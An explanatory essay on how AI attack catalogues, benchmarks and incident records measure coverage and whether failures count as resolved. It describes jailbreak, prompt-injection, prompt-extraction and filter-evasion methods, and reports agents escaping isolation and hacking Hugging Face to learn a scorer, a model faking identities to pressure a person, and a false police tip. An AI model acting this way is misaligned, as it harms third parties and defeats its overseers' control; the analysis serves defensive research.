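A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that lets researchers compare models, and anyone can check which attacks it includes. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) audits six public benchmarks for attacks on LLMs. The researchers, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, began with 932 papers from a database of LLM security research. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract every attack that an outsider could carry out on a finished model. This produced 6,366 mentions, many of them the same attack under different names. GCG, a method that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply with forbidden requests, appeared under 29 names.

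Merging the duplicates left 2,521 groups of attacks, which the researchers sorted into a taxonomy of 507 types. The papers contained examples of 401 types. The researchers added the other 106 from the wider security literature and by reasoning about what an attacker could do.

They then placed all 507 types of attack on a grid. Its four rows are the attacker's targets, and its six columns are the defences an attack gets around. Obfuscation, for instance, means disguising a request so that input filters miss it. The grid below shows the number of types in each cell and notes which cells at least one benchmark tests.

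| Target | Overriding instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio, video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass safety training | 78 (partly tested) | 108 (tested) | 125 (tested) | 53 (partly tested) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (tested) | 0 |
| Extract information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (tested) | 13 |
| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

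HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, covers the four tested cells in the top row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test AI agents against indirect prompt injection, cover the other two. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no cells because, like HarmBench, they test persuasion and obfuscation against safety training. Together the six benchmarks cover 6 of 24 cells, or 25 per cent. Iyer and colleagues' table puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells, neither of which HarmBench covers, although they write that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common.

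No benchmark tests attacks that disrupt a service, though such attacks work. One that the researchers cite made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens (the units of text that users pay for), and another cut a service to 1 per cent of its capacity with five requests a minute. No benchmark tests attacks on a model's internals either, such as suppressing the words it would use to refuse. On one set of harmful requests, that attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for GCG. These gaps exist partly because a benchmark for disruption has to record cost and delay, and one for internals needs access that most companies don't give to outsiders.

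The 25 per cent figure depends heavily on counting every cell equally. The tested cells contain 409 of the 507 types, so coverage by type is about 81 per cent. Iyer and colleagues mention this figure but reject it, because the crowded cells are those researchers have studied most, not necessarily the most dangerous. The objection is fair, but equal weighting is also a judgement, since it counts the single known way to disrupt a service by obfuscation as much as 125 ways to get past safety training.

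Both figures also rely on a loose definition of "tested". HarmBench has 18 attack methods, and its four cells contain 364 types. Since the researchers matched each method to one type, HarmBench directly tests at most 18 of the 364, about 5 per cent. Removing the two partly tested cells lowers coverage by cell from 25 to 17 per cent, and coverage by type from 81 to 55 per cent. An organisation could defend reporting any of these numbers as the coverage of public benchmarks.

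One tested cell contains no types. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both check whether injected instructions can make an agent leak data, but the taxonomy, which was built from 932 papers, has no type for that combination, presumably because the researchers filed such attacks under hijacking.

The audit has other limits. In a spot check, Gemini extracted 76 of 85 attacks and tended to miss the lesser-known ones. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reclassified 200 attacks and chose the same cell for only 80.5 per cent of them. The researchers left out attacks on training, papers in languages other than English, and AI companies' private test suites. Their finding about the empty row and column is more reliable than the exact percentages, because they placed the benchmarks on the grid by reading the documentation themselves.

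### Failures that don't fit

A company can defend against every entry in a catalogue and still suffer a failure that has no entry. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025), Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues looked for threats that ATLAS lacked. They collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS's own case studies, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from the research literature. From more than 300 articles, a system built on GPT-4o extracted the attackers' methods, the weaknesses they exploited and the stage of development they targeted.

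The researchers report several threats that ATLAS does not cover. They include stealing a model through a commercial LLM's public interface, leakage of data that a model has memorised, and a jailbreak in which the attacker repeatedly asks the model to compare candidate prompts and uses its answers to improve them.

ATLAS supplied 26 of the 93 threats, but that does not make its coverage 28 per cent, because many of the other 67 may fit techniques it already has. Foundjem and colleagues mapped the 12 incidents, and attacks from 14 of the papers, to ATLAS's tactics, and every one fitted at least one tactic. ATLAS's classification coverage of these cases was therefore 100 per cent at the level of tactics, which describe attackers' aims. That is not hard to achieve, because one of the tactics is as broad as "Impact". Gaps appear only at a finer level, and how many there are depends on how finely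 one distinguishes between methods. For example, ATLAS already had a case study on the replication of GPT-2, an early language model, so an editor could see the theft of a newer model as another example of a known method.

Some of the 12 incidents were also outside ATLAS's subject. In one, fraudsters cloned a company director's voice to steal $35 million from a bank. They used AI to attack people, whereas ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. The researchers' ATLAS data may also have been out of date when they published, since the catalogue had 33 case studies by September 2025, not 26.

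A better measurement would use incidents chosen independently of the catalogue and would record separately the reasons why some don't match. Suppose that out of 100 incidents, 60 match a technique, 10 match none, 20 are outside the catalogue's subject and 10 have too little detail to classify. Coverage is 60 per cent of all the incidents, 75 per cent if those outside the subject are excluded, and 86 per cent if those with too little detail are excluded as well. Only the 10 with no match are evidence that the catalogue needs new techniques. MITRE has used incidents in this way. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense reports that when MITRE staff mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks without continuous human oversight, they found new techniques as well as familiar ones.

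### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A harder case for the catalogues came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

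Several separate things went wrong here, and the catalogues are better suited to some of them than to others.

| What went wrong | Closest entry or category | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into another company's systems | ATT&CK's techniques for intruding into networks | The intruders were a developer's own test agents, not a hostile group |
| Agents acted outside the evaluation | "Excessive agency" in the OWASP list | Why the agents used their access in this way |
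| Supposedly isolated agents worked together | Multi-agent collusion, in Cisco's framework | How the agents got round their isolation |
| Agents attacked a company to learn how a test was scored | No close match among methods of attack | The failure itself |
| OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to its agents | No close match; an incident record could mention it | The failure itself |

The framework from Cisco, a network equipment company, aims to cover both security and safety. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) compared it with the older catalogues on seven dimensions. They gave their own framework a "Yes" on all seven, and gave ATLAS a "No" for content safety and for systems with several agents or tools. The ratings are a vendor's opinion of its own product. The "No" on agents and tools was already questionable, since MITRE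 had added techniques against AI agents that September, and it has added more since. The "No" on content safety is easier to accept, because ATLAS was never meant to cover harmful output that no attacker caused.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about a scorer. This was an alignment failure, meaning that the agents pursued something their developers didn't intend. Catalogues of attacks have trouble with such failures because their entries begin with an attacker who has a goal. MITRE could write a case study of Hugging Face with the agents as the attacker. Defenders at other companies would learn from it how the agents got in, but an AI developer would not learn why its agents did this or how to prevent it. Similarly, Chang and colleagues include alignment with human values in their definition of AI safety, but they organise Cisco's taxonomy by attackers' objectives and by 25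 categories of harmful content. An agent that hacks a company to understand a test fits neither well. It would fit better in OWASP's separate list for agentic applications than in its LLM list.

The AI Incident Database and AVID can record alignment failures like this one, at least as events or reports, since neither requires an attacker. The catalogues of techniques lack entries for the recurring failure modes behind such events, which developers could attach tests and mitigations to. A developer could have 100 per cent defence coverage of ATLAS and still have done nothing to stop its own agents from attacking a third party.

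### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species live in a forest but have seen only some of them. Statisticians have developed several methods that use the pattern of species found so far to estimate how many remain unseen.

Suppose a catalogue's editors have records of 200 incidents, which they sort into 40 types. Twelve types have occurred once, six have occurred twice, and the other 22 account for the remaining 176 incidents. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of an unseen type is the number of types seen once, divided by the number of incidents:

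12 ÷ 200 = 0.06, or 6 per cent

This works because an incident picked at random from the 200 can be treated as the next to arrive. It would be of a new type if none of the other 199 shared its type, which is true of 12 incidents. The editors can therefore expect their existing types to fit about 94 per cent of incidents in the near future. This forecast of coverage does not estimate how complete the list of types is, because the other 6 per cent of incidents might belong to one fairly common type or to a hundred very rare ones, and the rare ones could include the most harmful.

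Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates a minimum for the total number of types:

types seen + (types seen once)² ÷ (2 × types seen twice) = 40 + 12² ÷ (2 × 6) = 52

If many types have turned up once and few have turned up twice, the editors have probably missed many others. Here they have missed at least 12, so the catalogue is at most 40/52, or 77 per cent, complete. The same 200 records thus give figures of 94 per cent and 77 per cent, and somebody could call either one coverage. The estimate is also sensitive to small counts. If three of the six types that turned up twice had turned up three times instead, the minimum total would be 64 types rather than 52.

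Capture-recapture requires two separate searches. Suppose one team finds 30 failures in a system and another finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all the failures, its 24 are 40 per cent of the total:

30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60

The teams found 42 different failures between them, so an estimated 18 remain and their joint list is 70 per cent complete.

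The calculation assumes that one team finding a failure does not change the other team's chance of finding it. This assumption fails when teams use the same scanner and read the same papers, or when they specialise in different things. The benchmark audit can test the formula because the total is known to be 24 cells. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover two cells each and share both, so the formula gives 2 × 2 ÷ 2 = 2 cells. HarmBench and AgentDojo share none, so the formula divides by zero and the estimate is infinite. Benchmark designers choose their cells deliberately, which can make the estimate far too low or far too high.

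Failures also differ in how easy they are to find, and this makes the estimate too low even if the teams never communicate. Suppose a system has 100 failures, and each team has a 60 per cent chance of finding each of the 40 easy ones and a 5 per cent chance of finding each of the 60 hard ones. On average each team finds 27, and they share about 14.6, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives about 50, half the true number. Most of the missing failures are hard to find, but a patient attacker might still find them.

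Good-Turing and Chao1 treat the records as a random sample, but AI failures are not collected that way. A scanner can produce as many repeats as its owner likes. Adding 1,800 scanner results of types that were already common would raise the total from 200 to 2,000 and lower the Good-Turing estimate from 6 to 0.6 per cent, although nobody would have learned anything. Academic papers have the opposite bias because journals and conferences favour novelty. Iyer and colleagues found that about 18 per cent of newly reported attacks were new to their taxonomy, a rate that has been stable since a peak of 27 per cent in late 2023. This rate is roughly comparable to the Good-Turing figure, and it gives no sign that researchers are running out of attacks to find. But it describes what researchers publish, and the next attack on a real company is probably more likely to be of a known type.

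All three methods depend on people agreeing when two findings are the same. If the two teams in the example named their failures differently, and someone comparing the lists noticed only 8 of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise from 60 to 90. An attack with 29 names could look like 29 types that each occurred once. The results also depend on whether papers or techniques are counted. Iyer and colleagues checked their collection against an independent survey of attacks on AI agents and found that it included only 8 of the survey's 26 relevant attack papers, or 31 per cent. Their taxonomy already had the techniques in all 18 missing papers, because other papers in the collection had mentioned them. The paper count alone would suggest that there are about 3,000 relevant papers in all (932 × 26 ÷ 8), of which they had less than a third.

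Finally, the methods assume that the total number of failures stays the same during the search. Developers update models, change their instructions and connect them to new tools, sometimes within weeks. If the first team tests in March and the second in June, some failures that only one team found may not have existed when the other tested.

A developer can avoid several of these problems by freezing one version of the system, hiring two teams with different tools and backgrounds, forbidding them to communicate, and settling the rules for matching failures before either team starts. Some failures will still be harder to find than others, so the developer should treat the result as a probable minimum. Public catalogues can't meet these conditions, and an estimate of completeness from their entries alone would be little better than a guess.

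### When the list gets longer

Defence coverage and test coverage avoid guesswork by using a catalogue as the denominator, but the denominator changes whenever the catalogue's editors learn something. Suppose a company tests its system against 45 of a catalogue's 50 techniques, or 90 per cent. If the editors add 20 techniques that the company doesn't yet test, its coverage falls to 45 of 70, or 64 per cent. The company has lost no protection, and its existing defences may even stop some of the 20. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases of ATLAS, so the denominator for ATLAS can now change every month.

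The obvious remedy is to report coverage of the earlier edition as well. Here is how it performs in four situations after the editors add the 20 techniques:

| What the company does | Coverage of the earlier edition | Coverage of the current edition |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 70 (64%) |
| Writes tests for 10 new techniques | 45 of 50 (90%) | 55 of 70 (79%) |
| Lets 10 old tests lapse | 35 of 50 (70%) | 35 of 70 (50%) |
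| Lets 10 old tests lapse and writes 10 new ones | 35 of 50 (70%) | 45 of 70 (64%) |

The company that changes nothing and the one that swaps ten old tests for ten new ones have the same coverage of the current edition. Only a comparison with the earlier edition shows that the second company has stopped testing for attacks it used to test for. This comparison also prevents a company from blaming a fall in coverage on changes to the catalogue when its own testing has shrunk. With monthly releases, it would make sense to use one edition as the base for a whole year, so that companies can't choose the month that makes their coverage look best.

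The remedy works less well when editors reorganise entries. Suppose they split one technique into four, and the company's test exercises only one of the four. Coverage of the earlier edition stays at 45 of 50, while coverage of the new one falls to 45 of 53, or 85 per cent. Here the fall is more than a change in bookkeeping. The lower figure was always the better description of the company's testing, because the old entry counted as covered even though three of its variants were untested.

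The earlier figure of 90 per cent also overstates last year's coverage. Suppose the company tries the 20 added techniques on last year's version of its system and finds that 15 would have applied to it, while the other five depend on tools that the company has connected since. Measured against the techniques known now, last year's coverage was 45 of 65, or 69 per cent. Coverage therefore fell over the year from 69 to 64 per cent, not from 90 to 64, because of the new tools. Government statisticians revise old figures for economic growth when better data arrive, and a company could revise its old coverage figures in the same way if it had kept last year's system to test.

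## What it means to call a failure resolved

To work out its defence coverage, a company has to decide whether its defences address each failure, and it usually records a yes or no. In conventional software that is often good enough. Suppose version 2.3 of an online shop lets a customer order minus one book and collect a refund for it. A programmer finds where the code fails to check the quantity, adds the check and releases version 2.4. She also writes a test that places the same order, which version 2.3 accepts and version 2.4 refuses. The company now has a named defect, a list of affected versions, a patch, and a test that shows the defect is gone. By running the test on every later version, it can tell whether the defect has come back.

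CVE records follow this pattern, listing affected products and fixed versions. A patch can still fail if a programmer fixes only one of two faulty lines or customers don't install the new version. But there is a definite answer to whether version 2.4 accepts an order for minus one book.

### Where a learned model breaks the pattern

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues argue in *Position: Mind the Gap* that applying existing methods of cybersecurity reporting to AI is "doomed to fail". Their objections affect all four parts of the pattern.

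They think a named defect is less informative in AI because most weaknesses affect many models. In an evasion attack, for example, an attacker alters an input so that the model misreads it. This can work on almost any model, so defenders learn little from a report that one more model is vulnerable. It may also be impossible to prove what caused a behaviour, since bad training data, reused model weights or a piece of code could each produce it.

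A list of affected versions is harder to draw up because developers adapt one model to many uses. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of an attack that makes a vision system confuse red with green. In a self-driving car this could kill someone, while in a supermarket checkout it might misprice apples. Outsiders often can't check which products have the problem because companies keep their models and data secret as intellectual property.

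The patch is the hardest part of ordinary software security to apply to AI models. In ordinary software, correcting the code removes a fault for every user. Attacks on a model often work through individual inputs, and researchers have published dozens or even hundreds of methods for producing harmful ones, so blocking one input leaves the others. Responsible disclosure, in which a researcher gives the supplier time to fix a flaw before publishing it, is also harder to apply because there may be no fix to wait for. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that organisations instead collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, so that developers can use them in the next round of hardening.

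Suppose 300 wordings of an attack work on a chatbot, and testers report 50 of them. The developer retrains the model until none of the 50 works, and the retraining also stops 100 of the other 250. The chatbot now resists every wording in a test made of the reported ones, although half of the original 300 still work.

There is still a reasonable case for adapting CVE, because attackers usually attack products rather than bare models. A product has version numbers and a supplier who can change the ordinary software around the model. The flaw in the Cursor code editor has a CVE number, and so does EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. EchoLeak let an indirect prompt injection extract data without the user doing anything, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Bieringer and colleagues accept that CVE has some use here and cite a numbered flaw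 in TensorFlow, a machine learning library. They also write that it remains undetermined whether gradual changes to existing processes will be enough, a much milder claim than "doomed to fail".

The two positions are compatible if they concern different failures. A supplier can close the route an injected instruction took to a customer's files, and a CVE record can correctly list the version with the fix. The model's tendency to obey such instructions is a separate failure, and it may cause damage again if somebody finds another route.

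### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, a much older problem with a known cure. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A carelessly written program might look up a customer by pasting whatever the user types into a query such as `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Ann'`. If the user types `x' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes `name = 'x' OR '1'='1'`. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer.

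The cure for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a query with a blank in it, `WHERE name = ?`, and sends the user's text separately to fill the blank. If an attacker enters a command, the database just searches for a customer with that name. No rewording helps the attacker, because the database never interprets the text as an instruction. An auditor can also check that every query in the program is parameterised.

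A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* in December 2025. In it, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, describes a recruiter whose system asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides an instruction to approve her in her CV. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV in one context window, the text it processes at one time, and predicts the next token from all of it. Developers can train a model to give priority to their instructions, or mark the CV as data, but David C points out that these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

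He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, since there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary one, but he thinks they can only limit what a language model does when someone confuses it.

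OWASP's project on LLM risks changed its view in the same way. Its co-chair, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs that when the first list came out, prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers could largely avoid with enough care. He said that assumption proved false and that prompt injection is now commonly seen as unavoidable. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in the 2026 list, OWASP advises developers to restrict what the model may do and what its outputs may reach, to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

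Containment is attractive because it limits the damage from successful attacks without any improvement in the model. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to fool a customer-service assistant and succeed 2 per cent of the time. If the assistant can read all 10,000 customer records, each of the 20 successes exposes the whole database. Better training that halves the success rate would still leave ten such exposures. But if the assistant can read only the record of the customer it is talking to, the 20 successes expose at most 20 records. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, an identity-software company, told ReversingLabs that when a fooled agent is limited to one record, the result is a log entry rather than a breach.

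A developer can then check whether the assistant's credentials can open another customer's record. That question has a definite answer, as in conventional software, while whether a model will resist every wording is open-ended. But the restriction has to be outside the model. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports advice from Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a security training body, that instructions in a prompt are only suggestions. They recommend "default-deny", under which the surrounding software forbids everything it doesn't expressly allow.

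Containing an agent makes it less useful. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored article, describes the most exposed agents as those that can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Customers want those abilities, and the article mentions pilot projects that failed because the agents had too little freedom. In Google DeepMind's proposed CaMeL design, the model proposes actions and a separate program with fixed rules determines whether they are carried out. CaMeL is closer to a parameterised query than any filter is, but no mainstream agent product had adopted it when the article appeared.

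Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, accepts OWASP's advice in principle but expects companies to respond by adding more and more approval steps. He told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it is never quite the same twice, and that companies should focus on detecting failures quickly and tracing their causes. He has a point about behaviour, but a company can still approve an agent's permissions in advance.

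### The prospects for a complete fix

Developers and national agencies have fairly consistently described prompt injection as unresolved. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared it to scams and said it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Six months later, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, called it an unresolved problem in the architecture of generative AI.

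Cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that agents inherit the vulnerabilities of the language models inside them, so a phishing email could cause an inbox-monitoring agent to download malware. The Directorate advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. The agencies recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted in the company newsletter TinyFish. In July 2026, the Directorate still listed prompt injection among the risks of agents.

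Most of these statements rest on the same argument about architecture, so they are not independent evidence. None proves that a fix is impossible, and David C and OpenAI both word their statements carefully. Defences can also improve a lot even if the statements are true. Cross reports OpenAI's October 2026 figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99 per cent robustness against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against indirect injection.

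If the second figure means that the model resisted 97.13 per cent of the attacks in the test, each attack had a 2.87 per cent chance of success. An attacker who could make 24 independent attempts at that rate would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.9713²⁴ ≈ 0.50

For an agent that reads hundreds of emails a day, 97.13 per cent may be a large improvement and still not be enough. A record that allows only "open" or "fixed" has no accurate label for this, because "open" would hide the improvement and "fixed" would be wrong.

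### A graded status

A more useful record would list what people have established about a failure. Here is a proposal with eight grades.

| Grade | What somebody has to show |
|---|---|
| Observed | The failure happened at least once, and there is evidence of it |
| Reproduced | Somebody made it happen again on a named version and noted how often |
| Explained | A tested account of the cause predicts when the failure will occur and when it won't |
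| Detectable | A monitor catches the failure when it happens, with known rates of misses and false alarms |
| Mitigated | A change lowered its probability or its harm in a stated test |
| Verified by outsiders | People independent of the developer tested the mitigation and got a similar result |
| Recurred | After a claim of mitigation, the failure returned at a rate clearly above the one claimed |
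| Obsolete | The affected version or feature is out of use, so nobody can suffer the failure there |

A failure need not reach the grades in a fixed order. Security researchers can explain the basic cause of prompt injection quite well but can't remove it, while a developer can retrain a model and see a failure become rarer without knowing why. A record should therefore keep every grade a failure has reached, with its date, not only the latest. If testers reproduce five new failures and explain three of them before the developer mitigates any, the records will show what the testers have learned and that users are no safer yet.

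Whether a failure has recurred must be judged against a rate, because developers often don't claim that a mitigation stops every attempt. Suppose a developer reports that an attack now succeeds 2.6 per cent of the time. Two successes in 77 new attempts would be consistent with that claim. Eight would be very unlikely at that rate, so the developer should mark the failure as recurred.

"Obsolete" is the easiest grade to abuse. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos 5 had created fake identities during a test to pressure a real person into approving malware. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports the company's assurance that its newer models are less likely to do such things. If everyone stopped using Mythos 5, the failure would be obsolete in that model. The newer models would still need their own records, because the company is claiming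 that it has mitigated the failure in them, and someone has to test that claim.

### Three failures on the scale

In July 2025 an update to Amazon Q, a coding assistant that runs inside a code editor, contained a prompt telling the AI agent to delete files, shut down servers and remove cloud data. Amazon issued a patch two days later, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026).

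OpenAI found the second failure itself. It had trained a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser, and let the model test and refine each attack in a simulator before settling on a final version. One attack hid instructions in an email. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users.

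The third case involved no attacker. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a police site about unsolved murders, claiming it might have information. The tip went to spam and never reached the police. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

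The table gives a grade only where one of these three accounts supports it.

| Grade | Amazon Q prompt | Atlas resignation email | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Yes | Yes, in testing | Yes |
| Reproduced | – | Yes, by OpenAI | – |
| Explained | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Detectable | – | – | Caught once, as spam |
| Mitigated | Yes, by a patch | By OpenAI's account | Under way |
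| Verified by outsiders | – | – | – |

Amazon Q comes closest to the conventional pattern. The defect was a piece of text in one release, and anyone with the next release could check whether it was gone. The comparison holds only if the failure is "the update contained a destructive prompt". If the failure is "the agent would act on a destructive prompt", removing the text did not fix it. Whether the failure looks resolved therefore depends largely on which description the record's writer chooses.

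For Atlas, OpenAI describes its method in some detail but gives no success rate for the attack before or after the retraining, and mentions no outside test. Its claim is believable, since developers do make models more resistant by training them on attacks. But a reader can't tell whether the retraining cut the attack's success rate from, say, 50 per cent to 1 per cent or only to 30 per cent. OpenAI also reports that the agent treated the email as authoritative, but not which emails will have that effect.

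The explanation of the police tip is even weaker. The task explains why Claude was on the page, but not why it failed to see that a false tip in a murder case was different from a practice exercise.

### What existing records can hold

None of the catalogues can track a failure through all eight grades. ATLAS's maturity labels come close to "observed" and "reproduced", but they apply to a technique in general. Its mitigations are just as general, so they can't show that a defence worked in a particular product.

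AVID's four kinds of report likewise grade the evidence that a failure exists. A "measurement" with its data and metric could support calling a failure "reproduced". A "detection" means that a measurement passed a threshold, which doesn't show that the failure is "detectable" in the sense that a monitor would catch it in use. None of the four kinds covers what anyone did about the failure afterwards.

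In June 2025, Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and marked only three as containing incidents that a reader could reproduce. AVID, the AI Incident Database and MITRE's case studies were not among them. AVID has since added scanner probes that anyone with access to the same model can rerun, so it may do better now.

CVE handles "mitigated" best, since its records should name the fixed versions. But a supplier can list a fixed version without publishing the test used to check it, and for a model, that test provides most of the information about whether the fix works. The AI Incident Database can include a company's response to an incident, but that response may well be only a promise to fix the problem.

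Draft standards for reporting AI incidents build on the OECD's Common Incident Expression, which has 29 fields for details such as who came to harm and how. According to Bieringer and colleagues, none of the fields focuses on attackers or their ability to exploit a weakness. A report in this form could be strong evidence that a failure was "observed", but the next developer would learn little from it about how hard the attack was.

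Bieringer and colleagues want reports to include the exact version of the model, the attacker's steps and the root cause. If the developer won't share the model, they suggest demonstrating the same cause in a public model. In their example, a certain string makes a language model repeat sensitive training data. The reporter could show the effect on a public model, and other developers could then check their own. This would be a sound basis for calling the failure "reproduced" and "explained" without exposing confidential information, provided that the reporter has found the true cause, which Bieringer and colleagues admit may be impossible.

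### A defence that closed a category

A yes-or-no status can mislead even when the test behind it is careful and public. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tried to find out which defence is responsible when an LLM application passes a security scan. He built four small imitation applications, the first with no defences. The second had a refusal filter, which rejected requests that matched any of eight patterns common in known attacks. The third had budget controls, which capped the length of answers, allowed only listed models and limited requests to five a second. The fourth had both sets of defences, plus a login for its tools and a scrubber that removed credentials and personal data.

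He then ran the same 17 attacks against each application and counted the "findings", or pieces of evidence that an attack had worked. One attack could produce several findings, because the scanner tried it at several addresses. If a category's findings disappeared when he added a defence, he attributed this to that defence.

| OWASP category | No defences | Refusal filter | Budget controls | All defences |
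|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The method is good because a single score for the whole application would hide which defence mattered. In the column for budget controls, all twelve jailbreak findings disappeared, even though those controls can't recognise a jailbreak. Maiorano traced this to the limit on requests. The scanner sent its attacks in quick succession from one address, so the application rejected many of them for arriving too fast. An attacker who waited a second between attempts would have got through. As he points out, a company that later raised the limit for its best customers could reopen a leak it thought it had closed.

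For the second experiment he used a larger set of 60 attacks, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reword each one in five ways, and sent them slowly enough to stay under the limit. The refusal filter blocked 20 per cent of the jailbreaks in their original wording and 5 per cent of the reworded ones. For attempts to extract the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), its block rate fell from 25 per cent to zero.

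The fall in the blocking rate matters less than how low the rate was before the attacks were reworded. In the first experiment the filter had removed every jailbreak finding, so a company could have recorded the category as closed. On a broader set of jailbreaks, the same filter missed four out of five even without rewording. The application with all the defences also had no findings in the first experiment, but it blocked only 10 per cent of the 60 original attacks and 2 per cent of the reworded ones. Some of its defences don't apply to chat requests, so these figures don't measure its total protection.

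Maiorano also concludes that budget controls resist rewording, but they blocked none of the attacks before or after the wording changed, so their block rate could not have fallen.

The samples are small. The figures for system prompts come from eight original attacks and 40 reworded ones, and Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 rewordings by hand to see whether they kept the attack's purpose. Four of the five applications he tested contained no real model, and the fifth had Gemini behind its defences. That application blocked no more than the filter alone, but he does not conclude that safety training is useless. He also counted a refusal only if it contained a set phrase, so he may have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to commercial products, but the experiment shows how a category can go from closed to mostly open with no change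 in the defence.

### Test, effort, version and date

A status of "mitigated" is incomplete without a description of the test that supports it, including the attacks used and the rule for counting a success. Two companies could both use the status honestly, one after testing 17 fixed attacks and the other after testing 300 reworded ones, and a customer couldn't tell from the status which test each company had run.

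The record also needs to include how much effort the attackers made. IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mithil Roshan and Shashank Nagesh gave a coding agent stronger security instructions. The success rate of single-message attacks fell from 19.48 to 2.60 per cent, but that of attacks over several exchanges fell only from 75 to 46.88 per cent. Single-message tests alone would have made the failure look almost resolved, even though the instructions were only a partial improvement against longer attacks. SC Media's article cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which human testers who could adapt their attacks got past all 12 defences they tried.

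A test with no successful attacks shows less when it includes few attempts. If the attempts were a random sample of possible attacks, no successes in 20 would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. No successes in 300 would lower that limit to about 1 per cent. Real attackers don't choose at random, so the risk from a determined one may be higher.

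The version has to include the software and instructions around the model. According to IT-Online, OpenAI reported that its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure in cybersecurity evaluations fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's software and system prompt. The evaluation in which its agents attacked Hugging Face lacked those protections. Someone who recorded only the model's name could accurately have described the failure as either rare or common, depending on the setup.

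The record also needs a date, because attackers learn new methods even if the product doesn't change. A complete entry might read: "Mitigated, 3 March 2026. Version 4.2 was tested with its public instructions and tools. Two testers, free to adapt their attacks over 80 hours, succeeded in 12 of 400 attempts, compared with 96 of 400 on version 4.1." If an outside team then succeeded in 15 of 400 attempts in April, the developer could add "verified by outsiders" with that date. When version 4.3 comes out, both entries remain true of version 4.2, but the new version's status is unknown until somebody repeats the test.

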